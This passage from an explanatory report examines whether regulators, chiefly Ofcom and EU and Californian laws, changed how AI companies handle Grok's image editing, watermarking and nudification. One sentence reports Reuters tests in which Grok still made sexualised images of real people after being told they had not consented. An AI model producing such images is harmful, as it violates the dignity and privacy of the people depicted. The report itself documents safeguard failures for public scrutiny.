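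The companies changed their behaviour while regulators were investigating. X restricted Grok's editing of real people two days after Ofcom opened its case. It later closed a gap that had let unverified accounts view pornography, and SpaceXAI blocked sexual images and conversations for British users of the separate Grok service. Ofcom says these changes followed its discussions with the companies. The January restrictions also came amid public anger and action in other countries, so they cannot be attributed to British law alone. They were not completely effective either. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) mentions Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said the subjects had not consented.

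The evidence that laws led companies to mark AI-generated content is less direct. OpenAI adopted Google's watermark shortly before the European and Californian duties began, and Google opened its detector to everyone after California began requiring free detection tools. The timing is consistent with the laws having prompted these steps, but both companies had already worked on provenance for years.

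The nudification ban is three days old, so its effects can't be measured yet. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects it to make nudified images harder to produce and to push large companies to improve their safeguards. Regulators may struggle to enforce the ban against services based outside the EU.
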